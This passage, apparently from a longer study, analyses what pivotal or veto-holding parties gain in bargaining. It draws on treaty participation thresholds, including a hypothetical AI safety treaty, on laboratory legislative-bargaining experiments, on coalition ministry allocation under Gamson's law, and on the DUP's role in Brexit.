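A group can also be decisive for ratification and have no say over which treaty its country ratifies. Putnam imagines a country choosing between two treaties, A and B. Of its voters, 45 per cent would accept only A, 45 per cent would accept only B, and the remaining 10 per cent prefer B but would take A over no treaty. Either treaty would pass with 55 per cent, but neither could pass without the 10 per cent. If the foreign government wants A, the country ratifies A, even though the decisive group prefers B. Putnam uses the example to show that a divided country can find it easier to reach an agreement, because its negotiator can accept either treaty. The same flexibility makes it harder for the decisive group to get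 B.

### How a threshold creates a pivot

In a treaty among many states, the entry-into-force threshold determines whose refusal matters. Suppose five states hold 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 per cent of the world's advanced computing capacity, and an AI safety treaty enters into force once states with at least 60 per cent have ratified it. No single state can block the treaty, because even if the largest refuses, the other four hold exactly 60 per cent.

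If the largest state announces that it will never ratify, the treaty needs all four of the others, and each can block it, including the state with 8 per cent. Before the announcement, 13 of the 32 possible sets of ratifying states reach the threshold, and the smallest state could stop the treaty in 3 of those 13. Afterwards only one set reaches it, and the smallest state's power to prevent, on Coleman's measure, rises from 3/13 to 1. The increase comes entirely from another state's decision, since the smallest state's own capacity and wishes have not changed.

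If the largest state stays out and the threshold is 50 per cent, the smallest state cannot block the treaty, because the states holding 25, 15 and 12 per cent together reach 52 per cent. Each of those three can still block it.

| State's share | Can block alone at 60% | At 60%, with the largest state out | At 50%, with the largest state out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | No | – | – |
| 25% | No | Yes | Yes |
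| 15% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 12% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 8% | No | Yes | No |

At a 50 per cent threshold, the smallest state is never decisive, even when the largest state has ratified, just as Luxembourg never was in 1958. It would be decisive only if the other ratifying states held at least 42 but less than 50 per cent, and no combination of their shares falls in that range.

A state that becomes pivotal in this way usually does so late, after the negotiators have closed the text. Something similar happened with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change when the United States refused to ratify it. If the text is at 80, the smallest state, whose ideal is 30 and which accepts nothing above 60, will refuse. The others could reopen the talks, but every one of them would then have to accept the new text. A side payment worth 20 points, or an exemption, is likely to be simpler. However, the other three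 remaining states can make the same kind of demand, and if their combined demands exceed what the treaty is worth, it fails. A late pivot is therefore more likely to obtain a payment or a change of detail than a different design.

### Who gains from setting the threshold

Economists call these thresholds minimum participation rules and have studied them mainly in environmental treaties, where each state is tempted to let the others bear the cost. An example shows why a threshold helps. Ten identical states can each join a treaty at a cost of 4, and each state that joins brings a benefit of 1 to every one of the ten, including itself. Without a threshold, no state joins, because a state that stays out saves 4 and loses only 1.

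If the treaty needs all ten states to join, each knows that refusing would end the treaty, so it gains 10 − 4 = 6 by joining and nothing by refusing. With a threshold of nine, the nine members gain 5 each and the outsider gains 9. With a threshold of five, the members gain 1 each and the outsiders 5. A threshold makes each member pivotal, which in this example stops it from leaving but gives it no extra influence over what the treaty requires.

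The state that gains most is one that helps set the threshold and then stays out of the treaty. In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) analyse a three-stage game that determines both the threshold and the number of signatories. They find that only some of the states join, and that a binding threshold holds this group together. This helps explain why states accept such a rule even when some of them do not intend to sign, a puzzle that Carraro and colleagues raised in an earlier version of the paper. In the ten-state example, a state that is sure it can stay out would vote for a threshold of nine, because the rule keeps the other nine in.

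A threshold of ten gives the ten states the largest total gain, 60 points compared with 54 for a threshold of nine. But it also lets any single state that dislikes the treaty veto it. In *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2015) model unequal countries choosing the participation rule. They find that requiring full participation would be efficient, but that other outcomes can arise in equilibrium.

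*Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016) reports on a worldwide survey of delegates to climate negotiations, in which those from small countries with little bargaining power tended to prefer high participation thresholds. One possible reason is that a higher threshold can make a small state indispensable, as it does the 8 per cent state in the five-state example. Small states may also simply want assurance that the large ones will be bound before they are. The survey measured only what delegates wanted, so it doesn't show whether high thresholds got small countries better treaties.

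### Going ahead without the holdout

In the ten-state example, outsiders benefit from what the members do. Other regimes hurt the states they exclude, for example by restricting trade with them. In *Ruling the World*, Gruber argues that states may join such a regime voluntarily and still end up worse off than before it existed. They join because its beneficiaries have "go-it-alone power", meaning that many of them would still gain if the losers stayed out, so the losers cannot preserve the status quo by refusing. Gruber applies the argument to European monetary union and NAFTA, the North American trade agreement.

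A state with an ideal of 30 on the line and a status quo of 0 accepts any text up to 60. Suppose the others can adopt a regime at 80 without it, and exclusion, perhaps from the trade in advanced chips, would leave it 20 points worse off. If it stays out, its own law remains at 0, 30 points from its ideal, and exclusion brings its total loss to 50. It will therefore accept any text up to 50 points from its ideal, so the strictest acceptable text rises from 60 to 80. It signs at 80 and ends up 20 points worse off than before anyone proposed a regime.

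In the earlier example, a side payment worth 20 points shifted the treaty text just as far but left the pivot no worse off than under the status quo. With exclusion, the holdout itself bears the loss. An observer who sees only the signature could easily mistake one case for the other.

The other states have go-it-alone power only if they prefer a regime without the holdout to a text it would accept freely. Suppose their ideal text is at 80 and the holdout would accept 60, so that softening the text loses them 20 points. If the holdout's absence would reduce the value of their regime by only 10 points, they can credibly threaten to proceed at 80. If its absence would reduce that value by 50, because it hosts large AI laboratories or makes a machine that nobody else can supply, they would do better to offer 60. The threat therefore works badly against a state with a scarce resource. It works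 best against a state whose vote is needed but whose participation adds little, and changing the voting rule or the threshold may be enough to remove that state's veto.

The holdout must also lose by staying out. If it instead gained 10 points, for example by attracting companies that want to avoid the regime, it would be only 20 points worse off than at its ideal and would accept nothing above 50. An AI safety regime could both benefit and hurt outsiders. They would share in any reduction of global danger, but members could withhold chips or market access from them.

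States that go ahead without a holdout also write the rules that later members will face. *Flexible Integration*, a working paper on unions in which some members integrate further than others, describes an argument by Massimo Bordignon and Sandro Brusco that the first participants may settle on standards that ignore the preferences of outsiders and future members. Bordignon and Brusco would allow a group to go ahead only if it could commit to taking those preferences into account. The working paper itself treats free-riding as the greater drawback, and favours mandatory or minimum participation to remedy it. A holdout that fears bad standards needs a seat in the drafting, while one that hopes to free-ride needs a reason to join.

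States that would all gain from an agreement may still disagree about which one to make. In *Global Communications and National Power*, Krasner criticises the study of international regimes for concentrating on market failure, where states miss an agreement that would benefit them all. He finds that in global communications, including broadcasting, radio frequency allocation and telecommunications, states mostly disputed which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of agreements that cannot be improved for one party without making another worse off. He explains the choice by the states' interests and relative power.

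With a pivot at 30 and a proposer at 80, the frontier runs from 30 to 80. If the status quo is 0, both sides accept any text from 30 to 60. The pivot can block any text above 60, but its power to refuse does not determine which text between 30 and 60 is adopted.

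## Laboratory experiments on veto and proposal power

Since 1991, experimenters have had students play versions of the Baron-Ferejohn game for real money. Groups of usually three to seven people divide a sum under a fixed rule, without knowing who else in the room is in their group. The experimenter decides who may propose, how many votes a division needs and how much the sum shrinks after a rejection. If two sets of groups play under rules that differ in only one respect, that difference probably explains any gap between their results. Case histories of treaties and laws rarely allow such a comparison.

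### What a proposer keeps

Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, had groups of five divide $25 by majority vote. Each member wrote down a proposed division, a die roll selected one proposal, and the group voted on it. If fewer than three voted yes, the sum shrank by 20 per cent and the group repeated the process. Most groups played 15 such games, and each member received the earnings from four games drawn at random, plus $5 for taking part.

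With these numbers, the Baron-Ferejohn model predicts that under a closed rule the proposer keeps $17 and gives two members $4 each and the other two nothing. In the divisions that passed, proposers kept $8.30 on average, and the next best-paid member got $6.62. Proposers learned to ask for more, reaching $9 to $10 by the last five games, mainly because more of them had stopped paying the two members whose votes they didn't need.

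Proposers still had to pay a lot for the votes they needed. Members rejected all 66 first-round offers below $4 and accepted 113 of 118 offers of $5 or more. Five dollars was an equal fifth of the sum. Frechette and colleagues suggest that members used it as a rule of thumb for the least they should accept, because few of them could have calculated the value of refusing.

Other groups played under the model's open rule, which gives a second randomly chosen member the chance to amend the proposal. The model predicts that the proposer will keep $13 and that the proposal will be amended half the time. Proposers kept $6.21, against $5.47 for the next best-paid member, and only about a quarter of first proposals failed to pass in the first round. Proposers avoided amendments by paying nearly everyone. In the last five games, only 4 per cent of proposals gave two members a dollar or less each,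 compared with 65 per cent under the closed rule.

Frechette and colleagues tested whether practice would close the gap under the closed rule by running 25 games with a graduate student in each group who followed a program of repeatedly asking for more. The amount proposers requested for themselves rose to about $12. But on the three occasions when the graduate student proposed the predicted division or something close to it, every intended partner voted no. On three other occasions, the graduate student proposed keeping $15 and giving $5 to each of two partners, and the group accepted each time. No other participant ever proposed this division. Part of the shortfall therefore came from proposers who asked for less than they could have had.

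*The Determinants of Multilateral Bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2020) pooled comparable data from the majority-rule experiments published up to 2018. In groups of three that could not talk beforehand, experienced proposers asked for about half of the money, while the model predicts 67 to 83 per cent, depending on the cost of delay. In groups of five they asked for about 40 per cent, against predictions of 60 to 68 per cent. In the only experiment with groups of seven, they asked for 26 per cent, against a prediction of 78 per cent. The right to propose is thus worth one and a half to two times an equal share, far less than the model predicts.

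The cost of delay had no significant effect on how much proposers asked for, although in the model a higher cost lets them win votes with smaller offers. Voters did accept smaller offers when a refusal would destroy more of what was being divided.

Proposers may show this restraint partly because they fear revenge. After a proposal failed in a group of three, the other two members offered the proposer an average of 17 per cent of the money in the next round, about 15 percentage points less than they offered each other. The standard predictions assume that members ignore earlier rounds, so Baranski and Morton regard this retaliation as a main reason the data differ from the theory.

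They also found what they call an illusion of power. In some groups of three, members had unequal numbers of votes but any two could pass a division, as in the legislature with 49, 48 and 3 seats. Members with more votes still asked for more as proposers and were less willing to accept a given share from others. The effect on proposals faded with practice and would take about 21 games to disappear. A small party that is decisive for the first time may therefore ask for less than it could get.

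### One member with a veto

*Veto power in committees* (Kagel, Sung and Winter, 2010) tested Winter's prediction that a patient veto player takes most of the money. Committees of three divided $30. In some committees one member had a veto, as in Winter's model, and in the rest any two members could pass a division. A failed proposal shrank the sum by either 5 or 50 per cent. The 150 subjects each played ten games and received their earnings from one game, plus $8.

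Drouvelis and colleagues ran a similar experiment with students in Nottingham. Three members had up to 20 rounds to agree on how to divide 120 points, worth £3.60. Delay before that deadline did not reduce the total. The table compares their results with those from the 5 per cent committees of Kagel and colleagues. The shares shown come from agreements that paid only the veto player and one other member.

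| | Kagel and colleagues, predicted | Kagel and colleagues, observed | Drouvelis and colleagues, predicted | Drouvelis and colleagues, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto player's share when it proposes | 92% | 62% | 98% | 67% |
| Veto player's share when another member proposes | 80% | 52% | 98% | 61% |
| Agreements that paid only two members | 100% | 59% | 100% | 72% |
| Games not settled in the first round | 0% | 46% | 0% | 49% |

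A veto was clearly valuable in both experiments, but much less valuable than the model predicts. For comparison, in the data that Baranski and Morton pooled, proposers in committees without a veto player asked for 49 per cent in the later games, at the same 5 per cent cost of delay. The comparison is rough because that figure includes first-round proposals that failed.

Veto players in the Nottingham experiment learned to use their position. They averaged 70 points over all ten games and 79 over the last four, still below the predicted 118. In the last four games they never accepted an offer of 40 points, an equal third, while the other members accepted 42 per cent of such offers.

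The veto also delayed agreement in the experiments by Kagel and colleagues, especially when delay cost the players little. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* attributes most of the difference to proposals from members without a veto, which often failed at the first attempt. In Nottingham, games with a veto player grew longer as the players gained experience, but games without one did not.

When delay destroyed half of the money, members without a veto accepted smaller shares. The model predicts that veto players will also accept a much smaller share in that case, only 21 per cent when somebody else proposes. But Sung reports that members generally held out for more than their predicted share, including veto players when delay destroyed half of the money. The one exception was veto players in the committees where delay destroyed only 5 per cent, who accepted less than predicted when somebody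 else proposed.

### Does a veto outweigh the right to propose?

Kagel and colleagues also ran a treatment to separate the effects of veto power and proposal power. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* sums up the result as "veto power trumps proposer power". On its face, this contradicts the view that a pivotal actor has little say over what it is asked to approve.

The shares in the table support the survey's reading. When another member proposed a two-way split in the 5 per cent committees, the veto player got 52 per cent and the proposer got 48. In Nottingham the veto player got 61 per cent and the proposer 39. In the Nottingham groups without a veto player, proposers kept 62 of the 120 points in two-way splits and their partners got 58. A veto player got about 73 points when another member proposed and about 80 when it made the proposal itself. Having a veto was worth some 15 points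 to a member who had not proposed, whereas proposing added only about 7 points to what a veto player got. A veto player, unlike an ordinary member, also could not be left out of an agreement.

These veto players could still propose, however, and could expect to make one proposal in three if the bargaining continued. In Winter's model, their entire advantage comes from that prospect. If the veto player can never propose, another member secures its vote in every round by offering δ*v*, the discounted value of the share *v* it expects. That share is therefore *v* = δ*v*, so *v* must be zero if delay reduces the value of a share. The veto player gets nothing, like the pivot that faces a single final offer.

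Sung concluded that veto power becomes excessive when combined with the right to propose, and suggested limiting veto players' ability to propose, for instance by keeping them from chairing committees. The calculation supports this advice, although real members might well give a veto player something even if it could never propose, since participants in almost every experiment gave each other more than the model required.

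The other difficulty in applying the result to AI safety regimes is that proposals in these experiments only divide money. When a veto player gets a larger share, it has both changed the proposal and received a payment, so the experiments cannot separate influence over design from a side payment. They are good evidence that an indispensable party can get a large payment for its consent, but a party might do that without changing any of a treaty's rules.

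### Adding a member

Drouvelis and colleagues also tested their prediction that adding a weak fourth member to a group can remove a player's veto. In groups with the fourth member, the former veto player earned an average of 53 points instead of 70, the ordinary members earned 30 each instead of 25, and the new member earned 8.

The alternative coalition of the two ordinary members and the newcomer formed in 12 per cent of games. The former veto player usually still reached an agreement with one ordinary member, but in the last four games it got about 66 points from such an agreement, compared with 77 when it had a veto. Even an unused substitute can therefore reduce what a pivotal actor gets.

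### When every member has a veto

Unanimity gives every member a veto. Miller and Vanberg (2013) compared it with majority rule in groups of three dividing about £20, a sum that shrank by 10 per cent after each failed proposal. The Baron-Ferejohn model predicts that the proposer keeps 70 per cent under majority rule and 40 per cent under unanimity. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* reports that proposers under unanimity got more than the other members but less than predicted, so their share was between a third and 40 per cent. Nearly all agreements under unanimity paid every member, and groups took longer to reach them than under majority rule.

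In a later experiment, Miller and Vanberg (2015) compared groups of three and seven. Larger groups delayed more often under majority rule, but under unanimity both sizes delayed equally often. This is a little surprising because, under unanimity, the power to initiate action as measured by Coleman's index falls steeply as members are added. The students may have been easier to satisfy than the members Coleman had in mind, since they had nothing to gain from failing to agree, while Coleman's members could support or oppose an action for any reason.

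A veto is worth much less to each holder when everyone has one. A sole veto player can choose whichever of two partners will accept less, but unanimity requires everyone's agreement. Agranov and Tergiman found that whether members can be left out also changes what they say to one another when they are allowed to talk. In their 2014 experiment, groups of five divided small sums, about a dollar per member, by majority vote. Before a proposal, members could send any message to any subset of the group. Many privately told the proposer the lowest share they would accept, and the proposer picked those who asked for the least. According to *Legislative Bargaining Experiments*, the exchange resembled an auction for places in the coalition.

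Talking therefore helped proposers in the data that Baranski and Morton pooled. In groups of five whose funds shrank by 20 per cent after a failed proposal, experienced proposers asked for 56 per cent of the money when members could talk and 42 per cent when they could not, against a predicted 68 per cent. Baranski and Kagel (2015) found the same kind of competition in groups of three, where proposers asked for 61 per cent, close to the predicted 67 per cent.

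Under unanimity, in contrast, Agranov and Tergiman (2019) found that most messages went to the whole group and dealt with fairness. Divisions became more equal and groups agreed sooner. Members had no reason to undercut one another because the proposer needed every vote. A state is in the same position if a treaty requires its ratification, but if it is only one of several possible signatories, the others can offer to sign for less.

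In most of these experiments, everyone gets nothing if the group never reaches an agreement. Real parties differ in how well off they are without one, and Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2018) built that difference into an experiment. Groups of three divided €30, and a failed proposal could end the bargaining and leave the members with unequal fallback payments. Under unanimity, proposers offered more to members with better fallbacks. Under majority rule, they more often chose partners with worse fallbacks. Baranski and Morton describe the result as a contrast in who gets paid and who gets included. A member with a good fallback requires a larger offer under either rule, but the proposer must win that member's vote only under unanimity.

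Unequal fallbacks can also prevent agreement. In Merkel and Vanberg (2020), every second of discussion raised the chance of breakdown. Groups under unanimity rule talked longer and broke down more often than groups under majority rule, especially when members' fallbacks differed.

### Decisions that become the next status quo

In the experiments described so far, an agreement ended the game. In the committees Nunnari studied, each division of the budget stayed in force until the committee approved a new one. One of the three members had a veto, and a change needed the votes of that member and one other.

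Suppose a budget of 100 is initially split 40 to the veto player and 30 to each of the other two members, and all three care only about the present period. The veto player proposes 70 for itself, 30 for one of the others and 0 for the third. The member who keeps 30 is no worse off and votes yes. In the next period, the member with 0 has nothing to lose and will vote for a division that gives the veto player all 100. If one of the ordinary members proposes in between, it can take the other's 30 but cannot reduce the veto player's 70 without the veto player's consent.

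Ordinary members who look ahead will resist the first increase in the veto player's share, because it weakens their own position later. The veto player then has to pay its partner a premium for each increase, so its share grows more slowly. In the equilibrium that Nunnari analyses, that share still gets arbitrarily close to the whole budget without reaching it, however patient the members are and whatever they started with.

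Other theorists argue that patience matters more. *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining* analyses a very similar committee under stronger assumptions about which equilibria are plausible. It finds that the veto player can't always take everything, because ordinary members who are patient and start with large shares protect each other from expropriation. Each knows that its own share will be in danger once the other's is gone.

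In Nunnari's experiment, groups of three played the repeated game with and without a veto player and with different degrees of patience. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* reports that the veto player's share rose gradually, most divisions gave money to at most one ordinary member, and divisions that gave the veto player most of the budget tended to last. These results fit Nunnari's model. But divisions that gave substantial amounts to both ordinary members survived more often when the members were patient, as one would expect from the rival model.

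The experiment suggests that when members revise an AI safety regime every few years, a party that can block every revision can keep what it has won and wait for a proposal that adds to it. A single negotiation would not reveal this advantage. The advantage is probably smaller when the members are revising a common rule, because there are no shares for the veto player to move from one member to another.

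### Policies instead of money

Christiansen, Kagel and Georganas (2014) ran the experiment closest to bargaining over a text. They tested Jackson and Moselle's model of three legislators choosing a policy, with and without a budget to divide. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* reports that adding the money moved the policy, on average, away from the middle legislator's ideal, as the model predicts. With the money, first proposals also passed much more often, and the legislators were generally better off as a group.

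Private payments can therefore affect a policy as well as buy consent to it. But no legislator in this experiment had a veto, so the results do not show how far a legislator with one could move a policy towards their own ideal. An experiment that tested this would be the closest laboratory equivalent of the pivot at 30 facing a proposer at 80.

Even an experiment of that kind would leave out most of the work of writing a regime. Its subjects would choose a point on a line, already knowing what each point was worth to them. Negotiators of an AI treaty have to decide which models to count as dangerous, may disagree about what a clause would do, and can trade one clause for another. A small party with a good technical adviser might influence a definition without threatening anyone, and a large party might approve a text it has misunderstood. None of the experiments lets subjects do either.

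The subjects' inexperience and the small stakes are perhaps less serious problems. Frechette and colleagues acknowledge that students lack the sophistication and expert staff of politicians, and that the sums are trivial next to a real budget, but they point out that people also reject low offers in two-person bargaining experiments with much higher stakes. Groups may behave somewhat differently from individuals. Bradfield and Kagel (2015) let teams act as single members of a three-member committee, and Baranski and Morton note that the teams came closer to the theoretical predictions, with larger shares for proposers and fewer payments to members whose votes weren't needed.

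Unlike teams of students, coalition parties have voters, alliances and a parliament that must ratify what they agree. The ministries they divide are at least somewhat like a sum of money, so political scientists have used laboratory results of this kind to reinterpret Gamson's law.

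## Coalition governments: what small decisive parties obtain

When several parties form a government, they divide the ministries among themselves, so each party's share can be counted. In 1961 the sociologist William Gamson proposed that coalition partners share what they win in proportion to the resources each brings. In 1973 Eric Browne and Mark Franklin tested this on real governments, taking seats in parliament as the resource and ministries as the reward, and found a close fit. If this rule, known as Gamson's law, holds, a small party receives ministries in proportion to the seats it contributes, even when it is indispensable to the coalition.

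### How close the fit is

Paul Warwick and James Druckman later fitted a line through the data from many coalitions. Martin and Vanberg (2026), in *Refining Gamson*, use the same method on 910 parties in 308 governments and get nearly identical figures:

Share of ministries = 0.07 + 0.79 × share of the coalition's seats

Small parties in a coalition get a modest bonus in ministries at the expense of large ones. A party that brings 10 per cent of the coalition's seats can expect 15 per cent of the ministries, and a partner that brings the other 90 per cent can expect 78 per cent.

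Those two shares add up to only 93 per cent, although the parties must hand out every ministry. In a four-party government, the same line allocates 106 per cent. Martin and Vanberg solve this problem by comparing ratios of seats with ratios of ministries. For a government of two parties, their average estimate amounts to:

ln(small party's ministries ÷ large party's ministries) = 0.71 × ln(small party's seats ÷ large party's seats)

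A coefficient of 1 would mean strict proportionality. At 0.71, the party with a tenth of the coalition's seats gets about 17 per cent of the ministries, or two or three in a cabinet of 15. The relationship appeared to be the same everywhere under the older method, but it varies under the new one. If the coefficients follow the normal distribution that Martin and Vanberg assume, then in 95 per cent of governments that party's expected share is between about 11 and 27 per cent.

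Part of the bonus may exist because parties can't split a ministry and a partner will rarely accept none. The political scientist Gary Cox offers another explanation. In his model, everyone who could deprive the coalition of its majority must take part in the talks, including actors inside the parties. Ministries then go mostly in proportion to seats, with a bias towards small parties. This would explain why a small party gains so little extra from being decisive, because a faction of the large party can often threaten to remove the majority too.

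### Seats or bargaining weight?

Bargaining theorists object to counting seats at all, because the party with 3 seats has the same bargaining position as its rivals with 49 and 48. Ansolabehere, Snyder and colleagues (2003), in *Voting Weights and Formateur Advantages in the Formation of Coalition Governments*, replace seats with the smallest whole numbers that produce the same winning coalitions. Cutler, de Marchi and colleagues (2016), in *Cabinet formation and portfolio distribution in European multi-party systems*, give the example of five parties with 43, 35, 8, 8 and 6 seats, whose weights are 3, 1, 1, 1 and 0. The largest party needs any one of the next three to form a majority, and those three can exclude it only by combining. The party with 35 seats therefore has the same weight as a party with 8, and the party with 6 has none.

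In theory, a party's voting weight should determine its share of the benefits of joining a coalition. If two parties of weight 1 can replace one party of weight 2, competition should make the larger party's share equal to the combined share of the two smaller ones. In the Baron-Ferejohn model, when delay doesn't reduce the benefits, each partner receives a share of the benefits equal to its share of the total weight in parliament, and the party that forms the government, the formateur, keeps the rest.

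Ansolabehere and colleagues tested this on coalition governments in 14 countries between 1946 and 2001, and their article appeared in a journal in 2005. They estimated:

Share of ministries = 0.07 + 1.12 × share of voting weight + 0.15 if the party forms the government

The estimate of what a partner receives for joining is close to the model's prediction of 1. The formateur, the party that proposes the government, gets a bonus of about two ministries in an average cabinet of 15, a third of what the model predicts. Laboratory experiments also find that proposers have an advantage, but a much smaller one than the theory predicts.

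In 36 of the parliaments, three parties had equal weight. The formateur got 63 per cent of the ministries on average, and Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that Gamson's law fails there because it predicts an even split. But that prediction follows only if one replaces seats with weights, which Gamson did not do. The largest party in these parliaments had 44 per cent of the seats on average, the second 39 and the third 12. Strict proportionality would give the largest party 53 per cent of the ministries in a coalition with the second and 79 per cent in a coalition with the third. An average of 63 per cent is compatible with a mixture of these two coalitions.

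When Ansolabehere and colleagues reanalysed the same data, replacing weights with each party's share of the coalition's seats, their equation explained 87 per cent of the variation in ministries, up from 72 per cent, and the formateur's bonus almost vanished. They consider this the wrong test of the theory, because bargaining models refer to weight in the whole parliament, but the seat-share equation is still a better guide to what a small party will get.

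Cutler and colleagues raise another problem with the bonus. Researchers usually record the party of the eventual prime minister as the formateur, even if other parties tried and failed first. After the Belgian election of December 1978, for example, it took seven coalition proposals and more than 106 days to form a government. This coding method counts the prime minister's post both as evidence that a party was the formateur and as part of its reward. Michael Laver and colleagues corrected for this and found that the bonus disappears.

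Cutler and colleagues propose a compromise that seems to fit the evidence best. They jointly estimate which parties enter government and what each receives, so parties that receive nothing stay in the data. Bargaining weight helps predict which parties enter government, while each governing party's share of ministries follows its share of seats. These results suggest that being decisive helps a small party enter government but doesn't much raise its share of ministries once there.

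A small party also rarely gets to propose a government. Among the 36 parliaments with three equal weights, the largest party formed the government in 26 cases and the smallest in only one. If the formateur's bonus is real, it goes almost entirely to large parties.

### A law that appears when nobody follows it

The close fit of Gamson's law doesn't prove that parties bargain by it. In *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, Frechette, Kagel and Morelli (2003) asked groups of three to divide $30. Two members had 45 votes each and the third had 9, so any two could pass a division. In the version closest to real parliaments, each member's chance of proposing was proportional to their votes. Gamson's law predicts that the member with 9 votes gets a sixth of the money as a partner, and the Baron-Ferejohn model predicts a third.

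The small member did better than either prediction. *Gamson's Law versus Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory* (Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli, 2004), a later account of the same experiment, reports what experienced proposers with 45 votes paid when they paid only one partner. A partner with 9 votes got 42 per cent of the money, almost the same share as a partner with 45 votes, who got 43 per cent.

Yet when Frechette and colleagues ran the kind of regression that researchers use on real cabinets, members with more votes appeared to earn significantly more. They then simulated 198 groups whose members followed the Baron-Ferejohn model exactly. Votes were equal in half of the groups and split 45, 45 and 9 in the other half. The regression again linked votes to money, although the simulated members ignored votes when deciding how much to offer a partner. The link arose because members with more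 votes proposed more often, and proposers keep more. A variant of the regression designed to detect the proposer's advantage found no significant effect, although every simulated proposer kept two thirds of the money.

The 2004 experiment used a different procedure, in which members took turns demanding a share until the demands of a majority totalled no more than $50. Two members had 2 votes each and the third had 1. In one treatment, members with 2 votes kept only half of what they won, as if they had to share it with a colleague, so a sense of fairness should have favoured dividing the money in proportion to votes. Experienced members with 1 vote still got 46 per cent on average in two-member agreements, where Gamson's law predicts 33 per cent.

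Fréchette and colleagues show that the choice of regression determines which theory the data appear to support. Gamson also expected a proposer to choose the partner who would accept the smallest share. A regression that ignores this part of his theory supports Gamson's law, and one that includes it supports equal shares. Gamson's law fits much more closely in real cabinets than in any of these laboratory regressions, so the experiments don't explain the pattern in cabinets. But they do show that we can't infer from that pattern what a small party could have demanded.

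### From ministries to policy

A ministry is worth having partly because it can write laws. *Coalition Policy Perception* finds that voters expect small coalition parties to "punch above their weight" on policy, but still expect larger and more central parties to have more influence overall. Voters' expectations are weak evidence of influence, and researchers have looked for it in what governments do.

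One way to measure what small coalition parties obtain is to check which election pledges they keep. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed, Naurin et al., 2017) covers more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Parties that governed alone kept the largest share of their pledges, whether or not they had a parliamentary majority. Within coalitions, the prime minister's party was more likely to keep its pledges than its junior partners were. Opposition parties did worst, though some of their pledges were also fulfilled.

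The comparison with the opposition matters because a party may see its pledge fulfilled without having caused it. Thomson and colleagues also found that a coalition party was more likely to keep a pledge if another governing party had made a similar one. In Brian Barry's terms, some of a junior partner's success is luck. Its rate of fulfilled pledges, already lower than the senior partner's, therefore overstates its influence over the government's programme.

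Controlling a ministry might give a small party more influence over policy in that ministry's field. The minister proposes the bills in that field, and in a theory developed by Michael Laver and Kenneth Shepsle, coalition partners leave each minister largely free to set policy. A small party with the environment ministry would then write environmental law and have little say over anything else. Alternatively, the partners might hold every minister to a compromise.

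Martin and Vanberg compared these possibilities in *Parties and Policymaking in Multiparty Governments* (2014) by following government bills through parliament. They found that the resulting laws fit a coalition compromise better than they fit the position of the minister's party or of the median party in parliament. Their earlier work on Germany and the Netherlands suggests that the other governing parties enforce the compromise through legislative scrutiny. Parliament changed a minister's bill more when the subject divided the coalition.

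How much influence a ministry gives a party therefore depends on parliament. In a 2020 study of social policy, Martin and Vanberg found that policy follows the coalition's compromise where parliament has strong powers to examine and amend bills, and leans towards the minister's party where those powers are weak. A strong parliament thus helps a small party when a partner holds the ministry, but constrains it when it holds the ministry itself. Germany's Free Democrats held the justice and digital ministries while the European Union negotiated its AI Act, but they faced coalition partners in a parliament with strong powers.

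None of these studies can fully separate a party's influence from the wishes of the voters who elected it. A town that elects more Greens may want greener policies whoever governs it. Olle Folke's *Shades of Brown and Green* (2014) addresses this problem using Swedish municipalities, where councils allocate seats by proportional representation and a handful of votes can decide the last seat. Folke compared parties that just won a seat with parties that just missed one. Chance largely determines which parties win these close contests, so later differences in policy probably result from the seat itself.

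Folke found large effects of party representation on immigration and environmental policy, but none on the tax rate. Two small Swedish parties cared intensely about one of the first two issues, the Greens about the environment and the anti-immigration party New Democracy about immigration. This resembles the model in which a proposer grants a pivotal actor a clause that the proposer cares little about. Every party cares about taxes, so a concession on them is harder to make. But Folke measured the effect of an additional seat, whether or not the party that won it was decisive or even part of the governing majority. His results are therefore good evidence that small parties can shape policy on the issues they focus on, but only indirect evidence about pivotal parties.

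### The Democratic Unionist Party, 2017 to 2019

A small party can also support a government without joining it. In June 2017, Britain's Conservatives under Theresa May won 317 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons and lost their majority. The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), which wants Northern Ireland to remain in the United Kingdom, won 10 seats and agreed to support the government on confidence votes, budgets and laws on leaving the European Union, but took no ministries.

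In return, the government promised Northern Ireland an additional £1 billion, most of it within two years. The largest part, £400 million, was for infrastructure, and the rest went to health, education, broadband and deprived areas. The government also agreed to keep two nationwide pensioner benefits that the Conservative manifesto had proposed to cut back. This changed the national programme, although a government without a majority might have had to drop those cuts anyway.

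The DUP cared most about the terms of Brexit, and in December 2017 it clearly influenced their wording. May was about to accept a text that promised continued "regulatory alignment" on the island of Ireland, to avoid a hard border between Northern Ireland and the Republic. The DUP feared that this would create a border with Great Britain instead, and its leader, Arlene Foster, said that the party had first seen the text that morning. May broke off the talks. Four days later, Britain and the EU published a version with a new paragraph promising no new regulatory barriers between Northern Ireland and the rest of the United Kingdom unless Northern Ireland's own institutions agreed.

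That influence didn't produce a treaty the DUP would accept. The withdrawal agreement of November 2018 contained a "backstop", which would have kept the whole United Kingdom in a customs territory with the EU but applied additional EU rules in Northern Ireland. The DUP voted against the agreement all three times, and the Commons rejected it by 230, 149 and 58 votes. Switching the DUP's ten votes would have changed each margin by only 20, too little to reverse any of the defeats. However, some Conservative opponents of the agreement had said they would take their lead from the DUP, so its refusal affected more than its own ten votes.

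May resigned, and her successor, Boris Johnson, reopened the text. In early October 2019 he proposed that Northern Ireland's Assembly and executive would have to approve special arrangements before they took effect, and again every four years. This would have let the DUP block them, and the party supported the proposal. The EU and Ireland objected. The final text dropped the advance approval and let a simple majority of the Assembly decide whether to continue the arrangements later. It also removed the UK-wide customs backstop and placed customs and regulatory checks on trade between Great Britain and Northern Ireland. On the question that mattered most to the DUP, this was worse than the agreement it had helped to defeat.

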